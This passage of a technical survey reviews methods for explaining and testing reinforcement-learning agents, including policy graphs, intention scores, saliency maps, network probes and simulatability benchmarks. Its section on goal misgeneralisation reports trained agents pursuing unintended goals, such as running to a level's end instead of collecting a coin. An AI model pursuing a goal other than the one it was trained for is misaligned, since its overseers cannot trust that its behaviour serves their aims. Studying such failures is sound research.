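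The experiment covered 105 agents with different amounts of training. The agents kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.65 per cent of runs, and the surrogates did so in 78.16 per cent. When a coin flip at each step decided whether the agent or its surrogate chose the action, the success rate was still 72.95 per cent. When a random action replaced the surrogate's, the rate fell to 5.54 per cent. The agent could rarely make up for random actions, so the surrogate's actions must have helped keep the pole up.

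But the surrogates achieved their similar success rate by behaving differently. Across runs with the same starting positions, the correlation between agent and surrogate was only 0.26 for how much the cart moved and 0.55 for the pole's motion. Surrogates of agents from earlier in training even did better than the agents they were supposed to explain. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph gives a rough account of an agent's general strategy and may not explain every run precisely. It is not a reliable explanation of why the cart went left at a particular moment.

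Later papers from the group summarise this test as a reward difference:

ΔR = (average total reward of the agent) − (average total reward of the surrogate).

A large loss shows that the graph leaves out something the agent relies on. A difference near zero is weaker evidence, as the Cartpole results show.

### Entropy and the traffic light

We can also examine a graph without running it, by measuring how uncertain it leaves us about what comes next. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues split this uncertainty into two parts. Action entropy is uncertainty about what the agent will do:

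H_a(s) = −Σ P(a | s) log₂ P(a | s), summed over actions a.

World entropy is the remaining uncertainty about where the action will lead:

H_w(s) = −Σ P(a | s) Σ P(s′ | s, a) log₂ P(s′ | s, a), summed over actions a and next states s′.

Their sum is the number of bits it takes, on average, to specify the next action and state. For the cook facing the onions, the action entropy is 0.72 bits and the world entropy is zero, because each action had only one result. The score for a whole graph is the average over its states, weighted by P(s).

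An explanation with lower entropy can be a worse one, as the group's own toy example shows. A traffic light is yellow 50 per cent of the time, red 45 per cent and green 5 per cent, whatever the agent does. Going up on green earns a reward, and going up on red brings a penalty. The agent always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it picks left, down or right at random. One graph separates green from the other two colours, and another separates red.

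| States in the graph | Average action entropy | How often its surrogate goes up on green |
|---|---|---|
| Green; red or yellow | 1.15 bits | Always |
| Red; green or yellow | 0.95 bits | 1 time in 11 |

In the first graph, the agent goes left in 0.65 / 0.95 = 68 per cent of red-or-yellow moments and down or right in 16 per cent each. That is 1.22 bits, or 1.15 after multiplying by 0.95. In the second, red contributes 0.45 × log₂ 3 = 0.71 bits, and green-or-yellow contributes 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24. (The paper prints 0.89 and 0.71 instead. The second figure matches the contribution of red alone, and the ranking is the same either way.)

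The second graph has lower entropy because it is accurate at many moments when the agent's choice hardly matters, but it is wrong about the rare moment that earns the reward. Ignoring how common each state is would give rare states more weight, but rare states aren't necessarily important.

### The intention score

To explain behaviour by its purpose, an observer first guesses at a desire and writes it down as a set of states, S_d, and an action, a_d. For the warehouse robot, the states might be those in which its battery is low and it is at the charger, and the action would be docking. The intention score is then the probability that the agent, starting from a given state, will at some point perform that action in one of those states:

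I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path), summed over all paths from s to a state in S_d.

Paths that fulfil the desire on the way don't count a second time. For any state outside S_d, the score is the average of its successors' scores, weighted by how often each one follows.

Suppose that state A is the robot in aisle 4 with a low battery, B is the robot at the charger, and C is the robot stuck behind a pallet in the corridor. A leads to B with probability 0.8 and to C with probability 0.2. From C, the robot gets to B half the time, and otherwise somebody carries it away and the recording ends. At B it docks with probability 0.9, and otherwise the recording ends. The scores are

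B: 0.90
C: 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45
A: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.81.

An explanation that mentioned every outcome with a small chance of happening would be useless, so the observer sets a commitment threshold and attributes an intention only in states that score at least that much. Two measures describe the result. The attributed intention probability is the share of time for which the observer has an intention to offer:

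Σ P(s), summed over states with I_d(s) at or above the threshold.

The expected intention probability is how often those intentions should be fulfilled:

Σ P(s) × I_d(s) / Σ P(s), summed over the same states.

If the robot spends half its recorded time in A, 0.4 in B and 0.1 in C, the measures are as follows.

| Threshold | States with an intention | Attributed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A and B | 0.90 | (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.90) / 0.90 = 0.85 |
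| 0.85 | B only | 0.40 | 0.90 |

A cautious observer will explain less behaviour but be right more often. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the first measure to estimate interpretability and the second to estimate reliability, and let the person who receives the explanation choose the threshold. Reporting both measures is less misleading than reporting a single score, because it shows how much behaviour was left unexplained to reach a high success rate.

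However, the second measure averages the graph's forecasts rather than counting what happened. The forecasts assume that where the agent goes next depends only on its current simplified state, not on how it got there. Suppose that 80 recorded trips went from aisle 4 through the corridor to the charger, and 20 went from the packing table through the same corridor to the shelves. If the discretiser records only "in the corridor", the graph gives every robot there an 80 per cent chance of going to the charger. A robot that has just left the packing table therefore scores 0.8 for recharging, although none of the 20 recharged. The errors cancel in the average, so the expected intention probability would look fine. Counting the outcomes separately for each state, in recordings not used to build the graph, would expose the problem.

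### A hidden time limit

The formula also has no time limit. In the traffic-light example, the light eventually turns green whatever the agent does, so an agent waiting at red has a score of 1 for going up on green. The worse graph also gives a score of 1 if the observer counts going up in its green-or-yellow state as fulfilling the desire.

In practice, the published algorithm works backwards from the desire and drops any path whose probability falls below a cut-off, usually 1 in 10,000. With this cut-off, the better traffic-light graph still scores nearly 1, but the worse one falls to roughly 0.4, because its paths branch more and so drop below the cut-off sooner. The intention measures favour the better graph, as the group expected, but only because of the cut-off.

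The cut-off probably matters in the group's experiments too. One pair of Overcooked agents averaged 388 points in episodes of up to 400 steps, so it must have delivered soup repeatedly. By the formula, the agent that delivers the soup should almost always have a high score for delivering it. The group could attribute an intention to that agent only about 15 per cent of the time, and explains this by the agent's long idle spells. But an idle agent that will soon deliver soup still has a high probability of delivering it. With 2.13 bits of uncertainty per step, the probability of a typical path falls below 1 in 10,000 after about six steps, so the program would rarely look much further ahead. A limit stated in steps or seconds would make scores from different graphs easier to compare.

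### Answering what, how and why

The answer to "What does the agent intend to do now?" is the simplest. It lists every desire whose score reaches the threshold, which for the robot in aisle 4 is "recharge, 0.81".

A program can use two methods to explain how the agent will reach its goal. The first always follows the arrow to the next state with the highest score, so from aisle 4 it gives "drive to the charger, then dock". The second draws many random paths from the graph and reports how many succeed. It counts a path as a failure once the score drops below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would count every path where the robot gets stuck behind the pallet as a failure, although half of those paths eventually reach the charger.

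The first kind of answer can be too optimistic. In a 2025 paper by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, an Overcooked agent holding a dish stands in front of finished soup, and its score for serving is only 0.505. The plan is to scoop up the soup, go right, go down and deliver it. The plan shows the score rising to 0.82 after the first step, although on average that action raises it by only 0.08. The researchers looked further into the graph and found that the other cook often takes a dish at this point, and the agent then gives up on serving. Somebody who saw only the plan wouldn't know that it fails about half the time.

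To answer why the agent took an action, the program checks whether the action raises the score on average:

expected increase = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × I_d(s′) − I_d(s), summed over next states s′.

For the robot driving away from aisle 4, this is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.45 − 0.81 = 0. The result is also 0 for any agent that always takes the same action in a state, because the score is already calculated on the assumption that it will take that action. Such an agent therefore cannot get credit for the right move until it reaches a state where it can fulfil the desire. If an agent varies its actions, the increases and decreases must cancel out on average.

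As a fallback, the method treats the action as a gamble and reports the chance that it will raise the score. Here it would report that driving has an 80 per cent chance of raising the robot's score from 0.81 to 0.90. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the robot drove rather than fetching another crate. The graph can compare the two actions only if the robot sometimes fetched another crate in that state.

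### Soup in five kitchens

Overcooked is the method's main test. To make soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, scoop the soup into a dish and deliver it at a hatch. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues trained pairs of agents in five kitchens and built each graph from 1,500 episodes. They guessed that the agents had three kinds of desire: to put an onion in an empty pot, add one to a pot that already had some, and serve soup.

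They compared four discretisers. The first describes what the agent is holding, the state of the pots, and which move would bring the agent closer to each useful object. The second adds what the other cook is holding, the third adds the direction to the other cook, and the fourth adds both. In a kitchen with one pot, the first allows 155,520 combinations and the fourth about 6.2 million. Most of these combinations can't occur, but the recordings contain at most 600,000 steps, so the richer graphs have less evidence for each state.

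The results show the expected trade-off between action entropy and world entropy. For one agent in the simplest kitchen, switching from the first discretiser to the fourth lowered action entropy from 1.68 to 1.43 bits and raised world entropy from 0.44 to 1.02 bits. For an agent that acts at random, action entropy stayed at about 2.57 bits with every discretiser, close to the maximum for six actions.

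The best result comes from a divided kitchen called Random 0, where one cook must pass onions and dishes over a counter to the other. With the first discretiser and a threshold of 0.5, the researchers could attribute an intention to the receiving cook 77 per cent of the time, with an expected fulfilment of 91 per cent. The surrogate policy from this agent's graph lost only about 5 per cent of the reward.

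The random agent also scored highly for reliability. In a small kitchen, an agent that happens to be holding an onion next to the pot may well put it in by accident. But in the simplest kitchen, the random agent spent less than 0.1 per cent of its time in states like this. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows what share of the agent's time it covers.

The reward difference and the intention measures give conflicting results for another agent in Random 0, which had learned to work with an imitation of a human player. The pair earned 107.99 points on average. The table of reward differences lists −107.99 for this agent under the first two discretisers, probably because the surrogate earned nothing and the table reverses the sign. By the paper's formula, the figure would mean that the surrogate earned exactly twice as much as the agent, which is much less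 likely. With the third and fourth discretisers, which describe where the other cook is standing, the surrogate did about as well as the agent or slightly better.

Yet the intention measures for this agent barely differed between the four discretisers, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note is unexpected. A graph whose surrogate never delivers soup scored about the same as one whose surrogate cooks as well as the original agent. Both graphs' scores are averages over the original agent's recordings, and such averages can be accurate even when a graph merges situations that the agent distinguishes. So although the intention measures were meant to improve on the simpler ones, they cannot replace running the surrogate.

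The graphs were most useful for finding faults. In one run with the same agent, no intention was above the threshold for about 80 steps. Both pots were full of soup, and the agent was waiting for a dish that its partner didn't pass over. Later in the run, it stood by the hatch with soup in its hands and kept reaching for an onion on the counter, a situation that was missing from the recordings. The researchers guess that it had learned to keep the counter clear. In a different kitchen, the agent never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the desires, and its partner did all the work that earned the pair 102 points.

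### Real cars with human drivers

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving. They used 830 recordings of about 20 seconds each and described each moment by eleven features, such as speed, position in the lane and whether a pedestrian was ahead. The dataset doesn't label the driver's actions, so they inferred these from speed, acceleration and steering.

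Montese and colleagues call the car an autonomous vehicle, but people drove the cars that recorded nuScenes. (At one point they write that "the driver" fails to slow down.) The graph therefore describes the pooled behaviour of human drivers, as if they were one agent. The study shows that the method can handle messy recordings from real streets, but it provides no evidence about the policy of any self-driving system.

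At a threshold of 0.5, some intention could be attributed to the driver 75.7 per cent of the time, with an expected fulfilment of 92.0 per cent. Most of this comes from a single desire, keeping to the lane. It applies when the car is moving forward in line with its lane and isn't about to turn. The driver fulfils it by going straight, accelerating or braking. A driver in that situation has few other options, so the high score is weak evidence of what the driver was trying to do.

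The stop-sign results need similar care. "Approach" means braking or stopping near the sign, and "ignore" means doing anything else while moving near it.

| | Day | Night | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach: attributed | 2.6% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Approach: expected | 83.6% | none | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Ignore: attributed | 3.6% | 0% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Ignore: expected | 90.1% | none | 90.1% | 89.5% |

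The drivers seem to have intended to ignore stop signs more often than to obey them, but this does not necessarily mean that they ran the signs. A driver who coasts towards the sign before braking fulfils "ignore" first and "approach" a second later, and one who stops and then pulls away may fulfil "ignore" again. The same state can have a high score for both desires because the scores are separate forecasts and don't have to add up to 1. Identifying drivers who ran the sign would require defining "ignore" as passing it without having stopped.

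Both intentions disappear at night. Montese and colleagues suggest this could be due to a weakness in the car's vision, errors in the labels, or night recordings made in places without stop signs. A weakness in the car's vision can't have changed how people drove, so one of the other two explanations is more likely.

In one recording, the graph helped uncover an error in the data. The car began to change lanes to the left, but its score for that lane change rose only later. The researchers traced the delay to the dataset's map, which lacked a stretch of lane divider that exists on the road.

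In the same recording, another car cuts in without signalling and the driver brakes. When the researchers queried the graph for a reason, it produced the explanation that the driver braked to help change lanes to the left, because braking had a 20 per cent chance of raising that score by 0.008. Anyone watching would say that the driver braked to avoid a crash. The graph couldn't produce that explanation because, as the researchers acknowledge, the list of desires didn't include avoiding a crash.

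### Forecasts and aims

The intention score measures what the agent will probably bring about, including side effects such as heat from the charger. An observer who guesses that the warehouse robot wants a warm floor would write down the same states and action as one who guesses that it wants to recharge. Both guesses would score 0.81, 0.90 and 0.45, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't separate them, but the guaranteed-outcome test does.

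The score can also be high for things that no sensible observer would call an aim. If an observer listed "reach for an onion while holding soup" as a desire, they would find that the confused cook by the hatch fulfilled it repeatedly. An agent that tries hard but usually fails, on the other hand, would get a low score. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of someone who enters a lottery to win money. Their score for winning would be close to zero.

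A partial remedy would be to subtract the score that random actions would get in the same state, much as MacDermott and colleagues compare their predictions with random guessing. This would remove credit for things that happen anyway, such as a light turning green. It wouldn't help with the warm floor, because a robot acting at random would seldom dock.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) argue that the recorded policy captures the agent's commitment to the outcome, but persistent behaviour alone doesn't establish commitment. A score of 0.81 supports the claim that the robot will probably recharge, but the claim that it is driving in order to recharge needs further evidence.

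The measures also depend on which desires the observer thought of. The 2025 paper claims that adding desires makes more of the behaviour interpretable without affecting reliability. Reliability does stay the same for each existing desire, but the combined figure can change because it uses the highest score in each state. Suppose an observer of the warehouse robot adds a desire that scores 0.5 when the robot is stuck behind the pallet, and lower than the desire to recharge everywhere else. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of time with an intention rises from 0.90 to 1, and the expected fulfilment falls from 0.85 to 0.815. A desire broad enough to include every action in every state would score 1 on both measures without explaining anything.

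Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend looking for stretches of behaviour with no attributed intention and using them to think of new desires. This is a sensible way to get ideas, and the braking driver shows why observers need it. But if observers add "avoid a crash" after watching that recording, the graph can explain the braking only because they chose the desire to fit it, which is no evidence that the explanation is right. They should settle the new desire's definition first, then check its forecasts on drives they haven't used.

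## Tests that change the input or the network and rerun the policy

The low charge and the four-hour clock might each explain the warehouse robot's trips. When two explanations like these agree in every state the agent normally reaches, more recordings can't distinguish them. An intervention can refute one of them by putting the agent in a state where they predict different actions and then running the policy.

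### Two edited states

If the claim "the robot leaves because its charge reading is low" is true, the robot should leave whenever the reading is low, however recently it charged, and keep working whenever the reading is high, however long ago it charged. An engineer can test this by creating the two combinations missing from the log, a low reading soon after charging and a high reading long after. She then runs the policy on each and compares the results with unedited runs.

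| Edited state | Responds to charge | Responds to clock | Leaves if either applies | Leaves only if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low charge, one hour out | Leaves | Works | Leaves | Works |
| High charge, four hours out | Works | Leaves | Leaves | Works |

All four rules fit the log perfectly, and two edits are enough to tell them apart.

She may need to repeat the runs if the policy is partly random. Suppose the robot leaves with probability 0.9 when its rule applies and 0.1 when it doesn't. If it leaves with a low charge after one hour, this favours the charge rule over the clock rule by 9 to 1, or by 81 to 1 if it does so in both of two separate runs. She should also try an edit that should make no difference, such as changing the number on a crate. If the robot also leaves to charge after that edit, the editing itself is disturbing the policy.

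### Saliency maps

For agents that play video games, the best-known explanation is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the screen to mark the parts that most influenced a move. One kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the score for the chosen move changes as each pixel changes. Another kind edits the picture:

importance of a patch = score for the move − score with the patch blurred or blanked out.

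Chen and colleagues describe a refinement called SARFA, which gives a patch a high score only if removing it affects the chosen move in particular. Let Δp be the drop in that move's probability, and let K, between 0 and 1, measure how well the other moves keep their relative probabilities. The score is 2KΔp / (K + Δp). If blanking out the ball lowers the probability of "left" by 0.5 and leaves the relative probabilities of the other moves unchanged, K is 1 and the score is 0.67. If it also changes those relative probabilities enough to lower K to 0.5, the score is 0.5.

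A saliency map made by blurring parts of the image is a collection of small interventions. It supports the claim that the score for a particular move in a particular frame depends on certain pixels. But people usually infer more from it, for example that the agent is aiming at something.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the learned behaviour should change. Plain gradient maps did change, but those from some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, barely did. Those methods were largely picking out edges in the image, which don't depend on what the network has learned. A method that fails this check can't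 explain what a network learned, though passing doesn't prove that a method is faithful.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers that based them on saliency maps. Forty of these claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further evidence. For one of those three, the evidence was more saliency maps from other runs. Some claims were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

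They recommend writing each claim in a form that an experiment can refute, such as "these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour". They then edited the game's state and let the program redraw the screen. Blurring pixels, by contrast, produces pictures the game could never show, and it is unclear what a network's response to such a picture means.

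The first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and maps are bright around it, so people say the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways. If the map showed that the agent was aiming at tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, the area became fainter when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original map.

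This shows that the map is not evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. The agent may still aim at them, because the tests measured brightness on the map and not where the agent sent the ball.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less under every edit, usually because it died early, but the saliency map hardly changed. Changes in saliency and reward were only weakly correlated, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how it mattered or which changes would reduce the agent's reward most.

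The third test checked the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they come closer. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency. The measurements alone would have been enough to show that the pattern people had seen wasn't there.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them. Saulières still uses the blurred maps of Atari games as the standard example of explaining an action by its important features. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent plans by editing its network instead of using such maps, because interpreting the maps can be subjective.

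### The coin that moved

Explanations by purpose can fail in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. The explanation "It runs right to get the coin" fits those runs, and "get the coin" would have a high intention score in a policy graph built from them.

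Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in an unfamiliar environment keeps its skills but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. The test works only if the agent keeps its skills, since we could have learned nothing about the goal of an agent that fell into the first pit.

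Under the formal definition, assuming that the agent pursues some reward function must predict its path better than assuming that it follows a fixed policy with no goal. The reward must also be low, though *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition never specifies how low.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by making the coin invisible. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, shows why this comparison is necessary. Its agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference need not reflect a preference for coins, because the agent could just be better at avoiding monsters and lava. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than the invisible-coin baseline, so they may not have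 been completely indifferent to it.

"It wants to go right" is also an explanation by purpose, and it needs its own test. In the training levels, a wall stood next to the coin, so an agent heading for the wall would have made the same moves. Further experiments favoured "move right" over "move to the wall". They also showed that the actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to move in a particular direction, while the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to value a location. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have misdescribed its policy.

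The same thing happened in other games. One agent was trained to collect keys and open chests, but was rewarded only for the chests. When keys became plentiful, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

Training usually aims for the highest average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that this can leave such mistakes in place, because an agent can come close to the best average while pursuing the wrong goal. For example, if one level in 1,000 places the coin away from the end, and the agent loses all 10 points there, its average falls by only 0.01. The paper also proves that training to minimise the largest expected shortfall avoids the problem.

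In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that if the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent later went to coins anywhere. A log of this agent's training runs would look much like the original agent's, since both mostly run to the right.

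A test that moves one object can compare only a few possible goals, but Brown and Young (2026) compared many in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, with most agents learning one object and then another. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 24 objects, some in colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training, made 276 pairs, and each agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

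To find out whether these choices were consistent, they gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the favourite in 89.73 per cent of the rest. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects they had never had to choose between in training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem, so neither result can safely be assumed for a new agent.

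Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If the two objects shared a feature, such as their shape, agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An explanation based on an agent's last training task could therefore be wrong. Brown and Young have built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, which researchers could use to choose which edits to try first.

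### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Moving the coin shows where an agent is heading, but not whether its network represents the route. Bush and colleagues looked for such a representation in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of how its actions change the board.

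The network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that a square's numbers record the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each is up, down, left or right, or "never" if the agent won't do so.

They trained linear probes to read the answers. A probe has a list of 32 weights, w, for each possible answer. It multiplies each weight by the corresponding number for the square, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board. Their answers, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded routes became more accurate, as expected if the agent was still working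 them out.

But a probe can pick up information that the policy never uses. To test whether the routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, the edit is simply

new g = g + w, with w taken from the probe for the desired answer.

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box by either. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route, so confusing the agent wasn't enough. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

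| Layer edited | Walks the long route | With random weights | Pushes the box the long way | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random weights matter because they were often far from zero. They also varied widely between the five sets, so some sets must have diverted the agent quite often. The best evidence is the box result in layer 3, where the probe's weights worked about twenty times as often as random ones. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route after the edit.

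Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan without probes in another network of the same design. They inspected all 96 of its channels, which each hold one number per square, and labelled 59 as path channels. A path channel might, for example, be active on the squares from which a box will later move right. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing this to only 37 path channels, picked at random, lowered it by 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 channels that were not path channels.

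They also tried to make the agent choose a different move by editing the channels directly. This worked 86.3 per cent of the time with the box channels, compared with 82.5 per cent using a probe for box movements. For the agent's own movements, the channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time and the probe 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had found a predictive representation, not a causal one. That seems too strong for the box probe, which did nearly as well as the channels, but the probe for the agent's movements evidently relied on a lot of information that doesn't control the agent's moves.

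The highest success rates, around 99 per cent, came from overwriting channels that hold only the next move. These channels come just before the output, so overwriting them is almost the same as choosing the move by hand. Their higher success rates are therefore not better evidence of a plan.

### Language-model agents

In language models, it has been harder to both read an internal state and control behaviour through it. In Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments, a decoder could read the model's next move from its internal activity after it had finished reasoning, and was correct 66.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. They then replaced some of that activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the target was somewhere else. This changed the model's move only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or immediately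 before the answer. Replacing every layer's activity at the description of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model stores its map of the grid.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a starker mismatch between what a model's activity predicts and what editing that activity changes. A decoder using activity near the end of the model's reasoning could predict how firmly the model had settled on an action, with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline based on length. Yet pushing that activity towards a chosen action produced the action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as pushing it in a random direction. The paper tested only some layers and directions, and nobody knows of a direction that works in this model. We therefore can't tell whether the state has no effect on the action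 or the edit was the wrong one.

A third result falls in between. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) edited what models seemed to believe about their opponents in games, such as which card the other player held. The edits had consistent but small effects on the models' play. Evidently, beliefs can influence a model's moves without being their main cause.

### How edits can mislead

An edit may change more than the experimenter intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. If the engineer fits a worn battery to lower the robot's charge reading, the battery may also slow the motors, and the robot might be responding to its speed instead of the charge reading. Feeding the robot a false reading would avoid that problem, but could produce a combination of readings that no real battery gives.

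Edits inside a network carry a similar risk, because adding a large number may produce activity that the network never generates by itself. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line edits with edits that stay within the normal pattern of activity. Taufeeque and colleagues reduced the risk by erasing only what a channel remembered and letting the network recompute the rest from the current board. In agents with memory, the effects of earlier edits may also carry over into later tests.

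Unfamiliar states can be useful in a test of goals. The coin experiment worked because the coin was somewhere new. But unfamiliar states also allow another explanation. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might not recognise the coin away from its usual place, so it could have been after the coin all along and failed to see it. One could remove the coin from an otherwise ordinary level. If the agent still ran to the end, that would show that it doesn't need to see a coin to run right, though it might have learned to expect one there.

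An edit may change nothing because something else has taken over, as the voltmeter did for the robot's charge reading. The engineer then has to falsify both readings at once. Ten possible causes give 1,023 combinations to try, so researchers test only the ones they suspect. Backups like the voltmeter may be why Arghal and colleagues had to edit every layer at once, though they didn't establish that. A failed edit is much weaker evidence than a successful one, unless the experimenter can show that the same kind of edit works elsewhere in the network.

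A successful edit doesn't show that researchers have named a representation correctly. Bush and colleagues' edit for "never" made the agent avoid the short route, but adding a representation of a wall there could have had the same effect. The network may not represent "never" and "wall" separately. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network marks obstacles with negative activity in the same channels that hold its plans.

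Researchers can test a name for what a network does by deriving a further prediction from it and checking that prediction. The Sokoban agent, which lost 0.1 points for each step in training, usually takes the shorter of two routes, but it doesn't seem to compare their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels record length. The network extends its routes a few squares at a time, from the boxes and from the targets, and the agent usually takes the route that joins up first. Short routes normally join up first. Using this account, the researchers made the agent take the longer route.

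## Benchmarks that score an explanation by its predictions

Langosco and colleagues had to design an experiment specifically to test whether an agent was after the coin. A developer who wants to compare several explanation methods needs a test that works for any explanation. The usual test is based on the idea that a true explanation of a policy should help people predict what the policy will do. Simulatability is how well a person or another model can make such predictions from an explanation.

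In the simplest version, the reader predicts the decision being explained. This is too easy, because an explanation such as "it went to the charger because its battery was low" contains the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues call this problem leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) avoid it in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by asking the reader to predict the model's answers to other inputs, a test they call counterfactual simulatability. In their example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries seldom eat pork. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it was not.

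To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues first have a language model write further questions that the explanation might apply to. A reader then decides what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. The model under study answers only the questions with an implied answer.

precision = correct predictions / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

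Suppose an engineer tests the explanation "it charges when the battery is low" on ten edited states of the warehouse robot. If the explanation implies an action in eight of them and the robot takes that action in six, precision is 6/8 = 0.75. If pairs of those eight states are 30 per cent alike on average, generality is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Generality measures how varied the test cases are, so it is only a rough guide to how much of the behaviour an explanation covers. Chen and colleagues compared questions partly by the words they share, so ten differently worded questions about pork would look varied.

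Making a model justify the answer it had rejected lowered precision from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, which shows that precision can expose a bad explanation. Ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged about 80 per cent on yes-or-no factual questions, where guessing would get about half. Human ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012). Both models are long out of date, but later benchmarks, including one for game-playing agents, still use the method.

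### XRL-Bench and importance scores

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark built for explanations of reinforcement-learning agents, takes a narrower approach. It compares methods that score how much each feature of a state contributed to an action. Xiong, Hu and colleagues trained an agent in each of six games. In Lunar Lander, Cart Pole, Flappy Bird and the commercial basketball game Dunk City Dynasty, the state is a list of numbers, with 4 in Cart Pole and 520 in Dunk City Dynasty at the extremes. Breakout and Pong use images. The benchmark covers seven explanation methods for the lists, five of which also work on images.

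An importance score implies a prediction, since changing an important feature should affect the policy more than changing an unimportant one. Four fidelity measures test this:

- AIM(k) is the share of states in which the action stays the same after the k most important features are set to zero. Lower is better.
- AUM(k) is the same share for the k least important features. Higher is better.
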